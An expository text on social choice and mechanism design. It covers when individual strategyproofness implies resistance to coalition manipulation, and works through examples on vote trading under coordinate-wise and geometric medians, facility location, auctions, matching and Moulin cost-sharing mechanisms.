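If all rankings of four or more options are admissible, sequential inclusion fails because the domain contains profiles like the one in the admission example. Individual and group strategyproofness still coincide, because when there are no ties, the only strategyproof rules with three or more possible outcomes are dictatorships. Barberà covers this case with a weaker form of sequential inclusion. Le Breton and Zaporozhets use a different condition, which they call *richness*.

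In this setting, all voters have the same set of admissible preferences. This set, called the domain, is rich if, whenever some admissible ranking puts y above x, another admissible ranking puts y first and has x beating everything it previously beat or tied with. This only has to hold for options y that come first in some admissible ranking.

Suppose every possible outcome meets that proviso, and a coalition lies to move the outcome from x to y, which benefits all its members. By richness, there is a new ranking for each member that puts y first. We then change the members' reports to these new rankings, starting once from the honest profile and once from the joint lie.

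- **From the honest profile, the outcome stays at x.** Suppose one member's change moved it to w. A strategyproof rule allows this only if x is at least as good as w under the member's old ranking, so x beats w under the new one. But then someone who truly had the new ranking could gain by reporting the old one.
- **From the joint lie, the outcome stays at y.** If one member's change moved it elsewhere, someone who truly had the new ranking could get their favorite back by lying.

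Both routes end at the same profile, where the outcome would have to be both x and y. This is impossible, so the coalition cannot exist.

The universal domain is rich, and so are the single-peaked domains on a line or a tree. A rich domain can also be very small. One example has 12 sites on a one-way ring road, where people rank sites by how soon they reach them. Each person's starting point fixes their whole ranking, so only 12 of the roughly 479 million possible rankings are admissible.

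Richness and sequential inclusion overlap, but neither implies the other. The universal domain with four or more options is rich but fails sequential inclusion. Preferences based only on distance along a line satisfy sequential inclusion but are not rich. For example, someone whose best point is 50 prefers 70 to 20 and is indifferent between 20 and 80. Richness would then require a ranking with 70 first and 20 above 80, but anyone whose best point is 70 prefers 80 to 20 because it is closer.

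Protection against individuals can extend to groups even when no good rule exists. Le Breton and Zaporozhets consider two people dividing a fixed budget among three public goods, with preferences that favor balanced mixtures. This domain is rich, so any strategyproof rule also resists manipulation by groups. If every division is a possible outcome, such a rule never chooses one division when both people prefer another. They use this to show that one of the two people must be a dictator, a slightly weaker version of a theorem that Lin Zhou proved in 1991. With only two goods, the split is a point on a line and preferences are single-peaked, so median rules are available.

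### Preference reversal

Berga and Moreno proved a shortcut for showing that a rule resists manipulation by groups, and it works on any domain. The shortcut relies on a property called *preference reversal*, which comes from a 2004 paper by Kfir Eliaz. Under this property, the outcome changes only if somebody has switched from preferring the old outcome to preferring the new one.

A rule can resist manipulation by groups without having the property. In this example, adapted from Berga and Moreno, two voters each have only two admissible rankings of four options.

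| | Voter 2 reports y, z, w, x | Voter 2 reports z, y, x, w |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 reports x, w, z, y** | w | x |
| **Voter 1 reports z, x, y, w** | y | z |

Neither voter can gain by lying alone. In three of the four cells, at least one voter already gets their favorite outcome. In the top left cell, a joint lie would produce z, which voter 1 likes less than w. The rule therefore resists manipulation by coalitions. The outcome changes from x in the top right cell to y in the bottom left, even though voter 1 ranks x above y in both cells and voter 2 ranks y above x in both.

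In *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness*, Rao, Basile and Rao (2021) identify what preference reversal requires beyond group-strategyproofness. A rule is weakly group-strategyproof exactly when, for every change in outcome from x to y, at least one voter whose report changed liked x at least as well as y beforehand. Applying this to the reverse change shows that at least one voter whose report changed likes y at least as well as x afterwards. Preference reversal requires the same voter to meet both conditions, but in the table voter 1 meets the first and voter 2 meets the second.

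Rao and colleagues also show that strategyproofness alone implies preference reversal, even with ties, under either of two conditions. The first is that the rule has at most three possible outcomes, even if it chooses them from a longer list. The second is that the number of voters is finite and each voter's admissible preferences form what they call a *complete* set. For any voter who has not switched sides between x and y, a complete set contains an intermediate ranking that the voter could report in both profiles without changing either outcome. If nobody had switched sides, the voters could adopt these rankings one at a time until the two profiles were identical but had different outcomes, which is impossible. The universal and single-peaked domains are both complete.

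### Houses, partners and auctions

In all these results, one outcome applies to everybody. When people receive separate houses, jobs or shares of a good, each person usually cares only about their own. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2016), in *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies*, show that the equivalence also holds for well-known rules for matching, division, house allocation, auctions and cost sharing. They trace it to conditions these cases share, namely a rich enough domain and two properties of the rule.

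The equivalence concerns the weak standard, as a second-price auction for one item illustrates. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two bidders value the item at 100 and 80 dollars. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 80 dollars. If the second bids zero instead, the first gets the item for free and the second is no worse off. The auction therefore fails the strong standard, but it meets the weak one because only one person can win.

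With two items, even the weak standard can fail. Suppose one bidder values the pair at 10 dollars and has no use for a single item, while two others each want one item, at a value of 6 dollars. Under the Clarke–Groves scheme in which each winner pays for the loss they cause the others, the two small bidders each get an item for 4 dollars if everyone bids honestly. If both claim a value of 10 dollars, they still win but pay nothing. In their 2017 survey, Barberà and colleagues count Clarke–Groves mechanisms among the strategyproof rules that groups can manipulate.

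Mandal (2023) examines pairwise matching more closely in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*. Under deferred acceptance, people on one side propose in order of preference, and those on the other provisionally keep their best proposal and reject the rest. Rejected proposers move down their lists until no proposals remain. The resulting match is *stable*, meaning nobody would rather be alone and no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

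Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that no coalition of proposers can manipulate deferred acceptance, and Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that receivers sometimes can. Mandal strengthens the first result by showing that a successful coalition cannot include any proposers. When a coalition succeeds, no receiver is worse off, no proposer is better off, and the same people remain unmatched.

Mandal then proves that a stable rule is strategyproof if and only if it is weakly group-strategyproof, provided that people on at least one side can have any two outcomes as their first and second choices. If this is true of both sides, no stable rule is strategyproof, so the equivalence holds trivially. The equivalence fails when one side can accept several partners, as colleges do. Mandal's condition on preferences neither implies nor follows from the one Barberà and colleagues used in 2016.

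The properties that Barberà and colleagues require of a rule are not necessary either. *Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies* gives a different set of sufficient properties, which covers all the rules they considered and another family of rules based on priorities. These properties concern *bossiness*, the ability to change what someone else receives without changing one's own share.

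### Coalitions that don't know what others want

Group-strategyproofness compares outcomes one profile at a time, as if coalition members knew what everyone else would report. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2021), in *Robust group strategy-proofness*, show that uncertainty can make a joint lie worthwhile. Ann, Beth and Carol own objects a, b and c. They use top trading cycles, which is group-strategyproof. Everyone points to the owner of their favorite object, people who form a closed loop trade along it, and the rest repeat the process.

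Ann and Beth each value c at 10, the other's object at 6 and their own at 1. Carol wants a or b most, with equal probability. If everyone is honest, Carol trades with the owner of the object she wants, so Ann and Beth each have an even chance of getting 10 or 1, for an average of 5.5. If they both instead pretend to want each other's object most, they swap and each get 6 for certain.

The median rule has the same weakness. Suppose three people are choosing a fee. The first prefers 0, the second prefers 100, and the third is equally likely to prefer either. Honest reports give a fee of 0 or 100. If the first two both report 50, the fee is 50 whatever the third person reports. If losses grow with the square of distance, this cuts the expected loss for each of the first two from 5,000 to 2,500. Under a strategyproof rule, no individual can expect to gain by lying, whatever they believe about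 the others, but a group sometimes can even if the rule is group-strategyproof. A like-minded coalition choosing a common outcome still can't benefit, because honesty is at least as good for all its members whatever the outsiders report.

Kivinen and Tumennasan propose a stricter standard that rules out joint lies that a group's members can justify to themselves and one another under some set of beliefs. When deferred acceptance allocates objects, it meets this standard only if the same set of people has the highest priorities for every object, in an order that can vary between objects, and everyone else ranks below them in one common order. This priority structure is also necessary for top trading cycles to meet the standard, but it is not sufficient.

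### Obviously strategyproof mechanisms

The procedure that carries out a rule can also protect against manipulation by groups. In 2017, Shengwu Li defined a mechanism as *obviously strategyproof* if, at every point where a person might first depart from honesty, the worst outcome they could still get by staying honest is at least as good as the best they could get by departing.

An auction with a rising price passes this test. A bidder who stays in until the price reaches their value cannot lose money. Leaving earlier gets them nothing, and staying longer can only win them the item at a price above their value. The sealed second-price auction produces the same winner and price but fails the test. An honest bidder may get nothing, while a bidder who exaggerates may win at a low price if the other bids are low, so a bidder has to consider each possible set of rival bids to see that honesty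 is best.

Li proved that every obviously strategyproof mechanism is weakly group-strategyproof. If a coalition departs from honest play, some member departs first. Nothing has changed before that point, so this member could still get the honest outcome by staying honest. Under obvious strategyproofness, that outcome is at least as good for them as any they could get by departing, even if other members also depart later. So at least one member of the coalition does not gain.

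The converse is false, since the sealed second-price auction is also weakly group-strategyproof. The proof doesn't extend to the strong standard, because in the rising-price auction a bidder who would lose anyway can leave early and lower the price for the winner.

### Which conditions are necessary

Richness and sequential inclusion are each sufficient, but not necessary, for every strategyproof rule on a domain to resist manipulation by groups. Barberà shows that if individual and group strategyproofness coincide on a domain and on every smaller domain within it, all of its profiles satisfy sequential inclusion. Since smaller domains inherit this condition, it holds on exactly the domains where the equivalence remains true under any further restriction of preferences. The universal domain with four or more options is not one of them, because when preferences are restricted to separable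 ones, the admission rule is strategyproof but groups can manipulate it.

Finding a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a single domain is harder. For strict rankings of a finite set of options, Le Breton and Zaporozhets call this a challenging combinatorial problem. The later conditions of Mandal and of Rao and colleagues are again only sufficient for the equivalence.

When a domain fails the known conditions, each rule needs its own check, which can be shorter if the rule has few possible outcomes. Barberà shows that if a rule depends only on how people rank the k outcomes it can return, and no coalition of up to k − 2 people can manipulate it, then no larger coalition can either. With three possible outcomes, it is enough to check individuals, and with four, individuals and pairs. The result soon stops saving work when a decision combines several yes-or-no questions. Five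 such questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, so the result would require checking coalitions of up to 30 people.

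## Choices with several dimensions and the trading of votes

A fee or a closing time is a point on a single scale, but many decisions set several quantities at once. A town budget sets spending on parks and on libraries, and a clinic's site has a longitude and a latitude. The obvious extension of the median rule is the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of the reports on each dimension separately.

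As with the median on a line, no one can gain by misreporting alone under this rule if each person's preferences are separable across dimensions and single-peaked on each one. A person who misreports alone can only move each median away from the value they want, or leave it where it is. But two or more people can gain by lying together.

### Three voters and a town budget

A town is deciding how many millions of dollars to add to its spending on parks and on libraries. Voter 1 wants to add nothing for parks and 1 for libraries, voter 2 wants to add 1 for parks and nothing for libraries, and voter 3 wants no increase. Written as (parks, libraries), their best points are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Each voter prefers outcomes closer to their best point in straight-line distance.

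If everyone is honest, the median is 0 on both dimensions, so the outcome is (0, 0), at a distance of 1 from the ideal points of voters 1 and 2. Voter 1 cannot raise library spending alone, because both of the others report 0 for it. Voter 1 can raise park spending, but doesn't want to. The same is true of voter 2 with the two items swapped, and voter 3 already has the best possible outcome.

Now suppose voters 1 and 2 both report (0.5, 0.5). They are a majority on each dimension, so the outcome is (0.5, 0.5). This outcome is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 from each of their best points, instead of 1. Both gain, so the coordinate-wise median is not even weakly group-strategyproof.

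The two voters have traded votes. Each accepts half a million dollars of spending they don't want in return for half a million that they do. On a single scale, anyone whose vote a coalition needed to move the median would lose from the move, but with two dimensions that person can be compensated on one for a loss on the other. Each partner would do better still by breaking the deal, so such trades may not last.

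The trade harms voter 3, whose distance rises from 0 to 0.71. Whether the town as a whole is worse off depends on the measure. The sum of the three distances rises from 2 to 2.12, but the sum of their squares falls from 2 to 1.5, and the largest distance falls from 1 to 0.71.

### When a trade is worth making

Voters 1 and 2 gain because small concessions add little to straight-line distance. If spending on both items rises by t, voter 1's squared distance is t² + (1 − t)², or 1 − 2t + 2t². Voter 1 starts with exactly the park spending they want, so a small increase there adds only t² to the squared distance, while the same increase for libraries reduces it by almost 2t. The benefit is greatest at t = 0.5 and disappears at t = 1.

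*City-block distance* is the sum of the gaps on each dimension, like the length of a walk along a street grid. If voters 1 and 2 use it and weigh the two items equally, each unwanted dollar for one item cancels the benefit of a wanted dollar for the other, so they gain nothing from trading. If each voter counts a gap on their favored item three times as heavily as one on the other, trading benefits both of them again.

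| How voters 1 and 2 measure their loss | Loss at (0, 0) | Loss at (0.5, 0.5) | Loss at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| City-block distance, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City-block distance, favored item counts triple | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With equal weights and two dimensions, no coalition can profit. Suppose a coalition raises park spending by a and library spending by b.

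1. As on a single scale, the median for parks can rise only if the coalition includes someone who wanted no more park spending than the honest outcome. That member loses a on parks and gains at most b on libraries, so they join only if b > a.
2. The median for libraries can rise only if the coalition includes someone who wanted no more library spending. That member loses b and gains at most a, so they join only if a > b.
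3. Both conditions cannot hold. If only one item changes, the member who loses on it gets nothing in return. The same reasoning covers reductions in spending.

*Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2020) suggests that generalized medians resist manipulation by groups in this setting. The argument still works if everyone gives parks three times the weight of libraries, because the conditions become b > 3a and 3a > b, which cannot both hold. A profitable trade therefore requires weights that differ from person to person, with one member who cares relatively little about parks and another who cares relatively little about libraries.

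Even with equal weights, the rule meets only the weak standard. If the town gains two voters, one at (1, 1) and one at (0, 0), the honest outcome is still (0, 0). If voters 1 and 2 then join the voter at (1, 1) in reporting (1, 1), the outcome becomes (1, 1). Under city-block distance, this leaves voters 1 and 2 no worse off and reduces the loss of the voter at (1, 1) from 2 to 0.

A third dimension removes the protection, because a coalition member can then accept a worse result on one issue in return for gains on two. Tang and colleagues give an example with five voters, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1), at a city-block distance of 2 from each of the first three voters. If those three all report (0, 0, 0), that becomes the outcome, and each of them is at a distance of 1 from it.

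### Why no other rule does better

Replacing the coordinate-wise median with another rule does not help when people care about straight-line distance. Tang and colleagues prove this for every *strictly convex space*, meaning one where any detour off the straight line between two places makes the trip longer. Straight-line distance has this property, but city-block distance does not because many routes along a street grid are equally short.

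The theorem covers spaces of two or more dimensions where any point can be somebody's best point and can be the outcome. A rule is *unanimous* if it chooses a point whenever everyone reports that point as their best. In these spaces, every deterministic rule that is unanimous and weakly group-strategyproof is a dictatorship.

The proof starts with two people, who report x₁ and x₂.

1. **The outcome lies on the straight line between the two reports.** If it lay anywhere else, some point on that line would be closer to both people. They could both report that point, and a unanimous rule would return it.
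2. **If person 1 gets exactly x₁ when x₂ is different, person 1 is a dictator.** Suppose person 2 changes their report to a point x₂′ that is nearer to x₂ than x₁ is. By step 1, the new outcome lies between x₁ and x₂′. Every point there except x₁ is closer to x₂ than x₁ is, so person 2 would profit from the lie unless the outcome stayed at x₁. A series of such moves can take person 2's report anywhere in the space without changing the outcome. A further argument shows that the outcome also follows person 1's report wherever it goes.
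3. **The outcome is always one of the two reports.** Suppose it were a point y strictly between them. If person 1 reported y, the outcome would have to stay at y, or else someone whose best point really was y could get it by reporting x₁. Person 1 would then be getting exactly what they reported, and by step 2 would be a dictator. But a dictator who reported x₁ would have got x₁, not y.

Step 2 fails on a line because person 2's report cannot get to the other side of x₁ without passing through it, whereas in a plane it can go around. So on a line, a rule such as taking the lower report, which favors whichever person is on the left, is still possible.

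For larger groups, Tang and colleagues add one person at a time. They first treat everyone except one person as a bloc that submits a single report. The two-person result then gives all the power to one side, and they show that the left-out person can be chosen so that the bloc has the power. With that person's report fixed, the others have a unanimous rule that no group can manipulate, so by the result for smaller groups, one of them is a dictator. The left-out person cannot affect who the dictator is, since otherwise they would sometimes lie to hand the decision to someone whose best point is closer to their own.

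The result for straight-line distance is older. Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton first wrote up a proof in 1990 and present it in *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (2012). They fix person 1's report and study the set of outcomes person 2 can bring about. This set must be a single point, the whole plane, or a disk centered on person 1's report. They rule out the disk by moving person 1's report within it and finding a profile where someone gains by lying. If the set is a single point, person 1 is a dictator, and if it is the whole plane, person 2 is.

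Both theorems need a wide range of possible best points. Bordes and colleagues describe a town with only five possible sites, at the corners of a square and its center. The rule picks a corner if everyone reports that corner, and otherwise picks the center. It treats everyone alike, and no coalition can manipulate it because the center is at least the second choice of anyone whose favorite is a corner. If the sites are only the four corners, one person can decide the first coordinate and another the second, and no coalition can manipulate this rule either. But limiting the sites does not always make it possible to avoid dictatorship. When the sites form a circle and the rule can return every point on it, dictatorship is again the only possibility.

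Manipulation is harder to prevent when the rule must handle a wider range of preferences. Bordes and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Kim Border and James Jordan for people whose preferences link the dimensions, such as a voter who wants more library spending only if park spending also rises. If the domain includes all such preferences of a certain quadratic form, and the rule can return every point, only a dictatorial rule can prevent even individual manipulation.

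### What group resistance costs

A rule can avoid dictatorship by using a lottery, which people judge by the expected distance between the outcome and their best point. Tang and colleagues require the lottery to be unanimous and weakly group-strategyproof. If all the reports shift by the same amount in the same direction, the outcome must do so too. Under these conditions, the outcome always lies on the line between the same two people's reports. For example, the rule might choose the first person's report with probability 1/4, the second's with probability 1/4, and the midpoint with probability 1/2.

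The condition about shifting excludes some odd rules. One of them chooses the first person's report two times out of three. The rest of the time, it picks a point between that report and either the second or the third person's, depending on which side of a fixed boundary the first person is on. This rule resists manipulation by groups, but the boundary is unrelated to what people want.

With three or more people, none of the lotteries that meet these conditions treats everyone alike. They can also produce poor outcomes for the group. Suppose a dictator lives 1 mile from a village where the other n − 1 people live. Putting the facility at the dictator's home makes the others travel n − 1 miles in total, whereas putting it in the village would make only the dictator travel 1 mile. If two people share control and both live at the same spot 1 mile from the other n − 2, the total is n − 2 miles,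 which is n/2 − 1 times the best possible total of 2.

Rules that only have to prevent manipulation by individuals can keep the worst-case total distance much lower. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, calculate the coordinate-wise median's worst case in the plane for an odd number of people. They prove that no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike does better in the worst case. The table compares the worst-case total distance with the smallest possible total.

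| What the rule must resist | Worst-case total distance, relative to the best possible | With 101 people |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, treating everyone alike and leaving nothing to chance | √2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) | 1.40 |
| Groups, leaving nothing to chance | n − 1 | 100 |
| Groups, with a lottery that shifts with the reports | Between n/2 − 1 and n/2 | Between 49.5 and 50.5 |

When the goal is to minimize the largest distance between any person and the chosen point, requiring group strategyproofness does not worsen the best guarantee a deterministic rule can give. Tang and colleagues note that a dictatorship, which is group strategyproof, keeps the largest distance to at most twice the smallest possible. As on a line, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less.

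The coordinate-wise median also depends on which axes the designer chooses. If the designer turns the town's axes by 45 degrees, so that voters decide on total spending and on the difference between the two items, honest reports from the original three voters give (0.5, 0.5), the outcome that voters 1 and 2 previously got by trading votes. But other groups of voters can manipulate the new version, since turning the original example by the same angle produces such a group.

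Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, cites a 2026 result that choosing the angle at random lowers the worst-case ratio for total distance from about 1.41 to 4/π (about 1.27). Song works out the exact worst case for measures that give more weight to long distances, up to but not including the root-mean-square distance. Whatever the angle, no individual can gain by lying. But when the number of people is odd and at least three, the lottery treats everyone alike, is unanimous and shifts with the reports, so the theorem of Tang and colleagues implies that some group can manipulate it.

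### Choosing the start and end of a meeting

A range of times is also a choice with two dimensions, because it has a start and an end. Suppose one person wants a workshop to run from 9:00 to 13:00, another from 13:00 to 17:00, and a third from 9:00 to 17:00. Taking the median start and the median end gives 9:00 to 17:00, which is twice as long as either of the first two wants. If those two both report 11:00 to 15:00, the result is 11:00 to 15:00. For each of them, the start and the end are now both two hours off, whereas before one was right and the other was four hours off. They both gain if they mind one large gap more than two small ones.

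Yu shows that the median rule is the only efficient, anonymous and strategyproof rule for this problem when the number of people is odd, and that no such rule exists when the number is even. Among rules that depend only on people's favorite ranges, none for two or more people is efficient, anonymous and group strategyproof. For example, a group strategyproof rule that fixes the start at 9:00 is inefficient if everyone wants to begin at 10:00, and one that follows a single person's report is not anonymous.

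We can show by counting that the median range is efficient. Suppose there are n people, with n odd, and somebody proposes moving both ends later. At most (n − 1)/2 people want a later start than the median, and at most (n − 1)/2 want a later end. These add up to at most n − 1, so at least one person wants neither and would lose from the change. Similar counts cover the other ways of moving the ends. A trade can therefore help some people, as in the workshop example, but it always hurts somebody else.

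The count fails with three dimensions, because 3(n − 1)/2 is at least n when there are three or more people. Suppose three people divide a budget among three projects, and each wants all the money for a different one. Their best points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which funds nothing. If they judge outcomes by straight-line distance from their best points, all three would prefer an equal split. Bordes and colleagues report that with three or more dimensions, no rule is anonymous, efficient and strategyproof for people who judge outcomes this way.

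### The geometric median

In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) use the budget example to argue for another rule, the *geometric median*, which chooses the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports. In this example it gives the equal split. It does not depend on the choice of axes, and on a line it is the ordinary median. If each voter pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is, the pulls balance at the geometric median.

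Each voter pulls on the geometric median with the same force at every distance, so extreme reports have limited influence. A coalition of fewer than half the voters cannot move it arbitrarily far, whereas a single voter can do this to the mean. For this reason, machine-learning researchers use the geometric median to combine contributions from many users when some may be malicious.

A limit on how far a coalition can move the outcome does not remove the incentive to lie. In the town budget, the geometric median of the honest reports is about (0.21, 0.21), which is 0.82 from the ideal points of voters 1 and 2. If both report (0.5, 0.5), two of the three reports coincide and the outcome moves there, so the same trade still benefits both voters by reducing the distance to 0.71.

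The geometric median does not fully prevent manipulation by individuals either. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one of three voters is so far to the right that they always pull the outcome directly rightwards, and another votes strategically. All three voters pull with equal force, so their pulls balance only when they point 120 degrees apart. The outcome therefore lies on a fixed ray whatever the strategic voter reports, as long as no two reports coincide. An honest report does not produce the point on that ray nearest the strategic voter's preferred point, and the outcome can be up to 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 times as far from the preferred point as it would be with the best lie.

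In other cases, an honest voter can end up 10 or 1,000 times as far from their best point as they would by lying. The geometric median is therefore not even approximately strategyproof in the worst case. The bad cases arise when the other reports fall almost along a line, as they might when opinion is polarized on one issue. The outcome is then easy to move along that line but hard to move in other directions, so a voter can use their influence more effectively by reporting a point nearer to the line than their real best point. If many voters do this, the reports cluster even more closely around the line, which strengthens everyone else's incentive to do the same.

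Such extreme gains require a best point in a very particular place and an unusual pattern of reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for large electorates whose reports are drawn independently from a smooth distribution in five or more dimensions. The limit on a single voter's gain from lying then depends on how much harder it is to move the outcome in some directions than in others. Let Λ be the resistance to movement in the stiffest direction divided by that in the loosest. If Λ is 1, the possible gain shrinks to nothing as the electorate grows. If Λ is 4, the limit on how much farther the outcome can be from the voter's best point under honesty than under lying is between 25% and 300%.

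El-Mhamdi and colleagues also simulated 500,000 reports in two dimensions and a bloc of 5,000 voters who wanted the same outcome. Under the geometric median, the bloc could gain more by lying when the reports were spread more unevenly. A like-minded bloc cannot gain under an exactly strategyproof rule such as the coordinate-wise median, so the geometric median is less resistant to this kind of manipulation. Rescaling the dimensions to weaken the pull along polarized ones can reduce the incentive to lie, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to find the right scale in general.

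### Limits on what a trade can gain

If no acceptable rule can prevent all group lies, a designer might settle for keeping the gains small. Sui and Boutilier (2015), in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, call a rule ε-group-strategyproof if no coalition can lie and bring every member more than ε closer to their best point. They prove that generalized medians in several dimensions do not meet this standard for any fixed ε. The town budget shows why. Voters 1 and 2 each gain 0.29 when they want an extra 1 million dollars, but they each gain 29 if every figure is 100 times larger. Both gains are 29% of the original distance. Limiting the range of possible outcomes also limits the absolute gain.

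Sui and Boutilier then calculate a limit on how much the members of a particular coalition can gain when their best points are known. Each member's circle is centered on their best point and passes through the honest outcome. A trade can benefit all the members only if the new outcome lies inside every circle. For voters 1 and 2, both circles have a radius of 1, and the point in their overlap nearest to voter 1's best point is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 away from it. Neither voter can therefore gain more than 0.59 from any trade the other would accept, about twice what each gains from the even trade.

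They also tested these rules, along with versions that choose several sites or only from a fixed list, on data about elections and facility locations. Successful manipulation was unlikely, and both the manipulators' gains and the effect on everyone else were much smaller than the theoretical limits.

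## Cost-sharing rules that resist groups: Moulin mechanisms

Vote trading is possible because a single outcome settles several issues for everybody. But when people share the cost of a service, each person usually cares only about whether they get it and what they pay. Moulin mechanisms, a large family of rules for this problem, meet even the strong standard. They are named after Hervé Moulin, who also described the median rules.

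### Bidding for a service

In *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, Schoppmann (2009) gives the example of freight companies that want a cargo airport to open on Sundays. Each flight either gets a slot or doesn't, each company knows how much a slot is worth to it, and the airport has to recover its costs.

Person i values the service at vᵢ dollars. If they get it for pᵢ dollars, they gain vᵢ − pᵢ. Otherwise, they pay nothing and gain nothing. Serving a group S costs C(S), which everybody knows. Each person submits a bid, and the rule determines who gets the service and what each of them pays. A bid is honest if it equals vᵢ.

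*Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) imposes three conditions on cost-sharing rules: nobody pays a negative price, nobody who bids honestly is worse off than if they had stayed away, and anyone can guarantee themselves the service by bidding high enough. A rule is *budget-balanced* if the payments always add up to exactly the cost.

A Moulin mechanism starts from a table of cost shares, which lists what each member of each possible group would pay if the mechanism served exactly that group. *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) describes the mechanism as a simulated auction with rising prices.

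1. Collect the bids, and start with everyone as a candidate.
2. Quote each remaining candidate their share of the cost of serving all the remaining candidates.
3. If every bid is at least as high as the bidder's quote, serve all the remaining candidates at those prices and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove someone whose bid is below their quote and return to step 2.

The shares must be *cross-monotonic*, meaning that nobody's share rises when more people join. If ξ(i, S) is person i's share in group S, then ξ(i, S) ≥ ξ(i, T) whenever S is contained in T. Quotes therefore never fall as candidates leave, so someone who refuses one quote would also refuse every later one. When several bids are too low, the order in which the mechanism removes those candidates doesn't affect the outcome.

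### A service that costs 12 dollars

Suppose a service costs 12 dollars however many people use it, and the users split the cost equally. One user pays 12 dollars, two pay 6 each, and three pay 4 each.

| Values | At 4 dollars each | At 6 dollars each | At 12 dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 and 3 | Third person refuses | Both accept | – | First two pay 6 each |
| 11.90, 5.90 and 3.90 | Third person refuses | Second person refuses | First person refuses | Nobody gets the service |

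In the first case, the two users gain 1 dollar each. They would gain 3 dollars each if the third person bid 4, because all three would then pay 4. But the third person would pay 4 dollars for something worth 3 to them, so they won't overbid unless the others compensate them. The strong standard does not account for payments between members.

In the second case, the three values add up to 21.70 dollars, 9.70 more than the cost, yet everyone goes without. The third person could prevent this by bidding 4 dollars and would lose only 10 cents. Prices of 7, 3 and 2 dollars would make all three people better off, but this mechanism never charges those prices.

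### Why no coalition can gain

Let S be the group served when everyone bids honestly, and S′ the group served when some coalition lies. Suppose first that S′ includes someone outside S.

1. Run the mechanism on the honest bids and watch whom it removes. Let j be the first person it removes who belongs to S′.
2. Everyone removed before j is outside S′, so when j leaves, the remaining candidates include all of S′. At that point j's quote is higher than vⱼ.
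3. By cross-monotonicity, j's share in S′ is at least as high as that quote. The lie therefore makes j pay more than the service is worth to them.
4. An outsider bids honestly and would have refused this price, so j belongs to the coalition. Honesty would have given j a gain of zero, so the lie makes j worse off.

In the only remaining case, everyone in S′ is also in S. The lie has then shrunk the served group or left it unchanged, so those who keep the service pay at least as much as before. Those who lose it give up a gain that was at least zero, so nobody is better off.

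A coalition's joint lie therefore cannot help anyone, inside or outside the coalition, without hurting one of its members, so Moulin mechanisms are strongly group-strategyproof.

The proof requires the mechanism to keep anyone whose bid equals their quote, as step 3 does. Suppose the mechanism dropped such people instead, and the values are 7, 7 and 4. The third person could then bid 5, which would cut the others' price from 6 dollars to 4 without making the third person worse off.

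### Costs that people can share this way

Cross-monotonic shares that add up to the full cost always exist if the cost function is *submodular*, meaning that the cost of adding a given person never rises as the group grows. *Submodularity Gaps for Selected Network Design and Matching Problems* (2023) describes one way to find such shares. Each person pays the average amount their arrival adds to the cost when the group's members join in a random order. These payments are called the *Shapley shares*.

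For example, suppose it costs $12 to lay a water pipe to a near house and another $6 to extend it to a far one. If both houses want water, the Shapley shares split the cost of the first stretch equally and charge the second to the far house, so the near house pays $6 and the far house pays $12. If only one house wanted water, the near house would pay $12 or the far house would pay $18.

The shares can also favor people with a stronger claim. If the near house has priority, it can pay nothing while the far house pays 18 dollars, since the far house alone would need the whole pipe. If the far house has priority, it pays only the 6 dollars that its connection adds, and the near house pays 12. These shares are also cross-monotonic. Moulin and Shenker report that for submodular costs, every budget-balanced and strongly group-strategyproof rule that meets their three conditions gives everyone the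 same gains as some Moulin mechanism.

Budget-balanced cross-monotonic shares also remove the incentive for a group to leave and buy the service for itself, because each member would pay at least as much in the smaller group. Group-strategyproofness protects against lying instead, and some applications need only one of these protections. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) compares ways to divide costs among electricity consumers who buy through a common facilitator. It checks whether any group would do better by leaving but ignores lying, because the facilitator forecasts all demand, so consumers have nothing to misreport.

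### Budget balance against efficiency

The *welfare* from serving a group is its members' total value minus the cost of serving them, and a rule is *efficient* here if it always serves the group with the greatest welfare. Jerry Green, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1976 that no strategyproof rule can always be efficient and also cover its cost exactly. In *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, Moulin and Shenker (2001) compare what a designer gets by giving up efficiency with what a designer gets by giving up exact cost coverage.

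If the designer gives up budget balance, only one Clarke–Groves mechanism meets certain conditions. When three people value the service at $11.90, $5.90 and $3.90, it serves all of them but collects only $2.20 of the $12 cost, and groups can manipulate it. A designer who gives up efficiency instead can use any Moulin mechanism.

Within that family, Moulin and Shenker prove that Shapley shares have the smallest worst-case welfare loss for any submodular cost. In the 12-dollar example, the Shapley shares are equal. Suppose all three people should get the service but nobody does. The last person to leave refused to pay 12 dollars, the one before refused 6, and the first refused 4, so their values total less than 22 dollars. Serving all three would cost 12 dollars, so the loss is less than 10 dollars. The 9.70 dollars lost above is close to the worst case.

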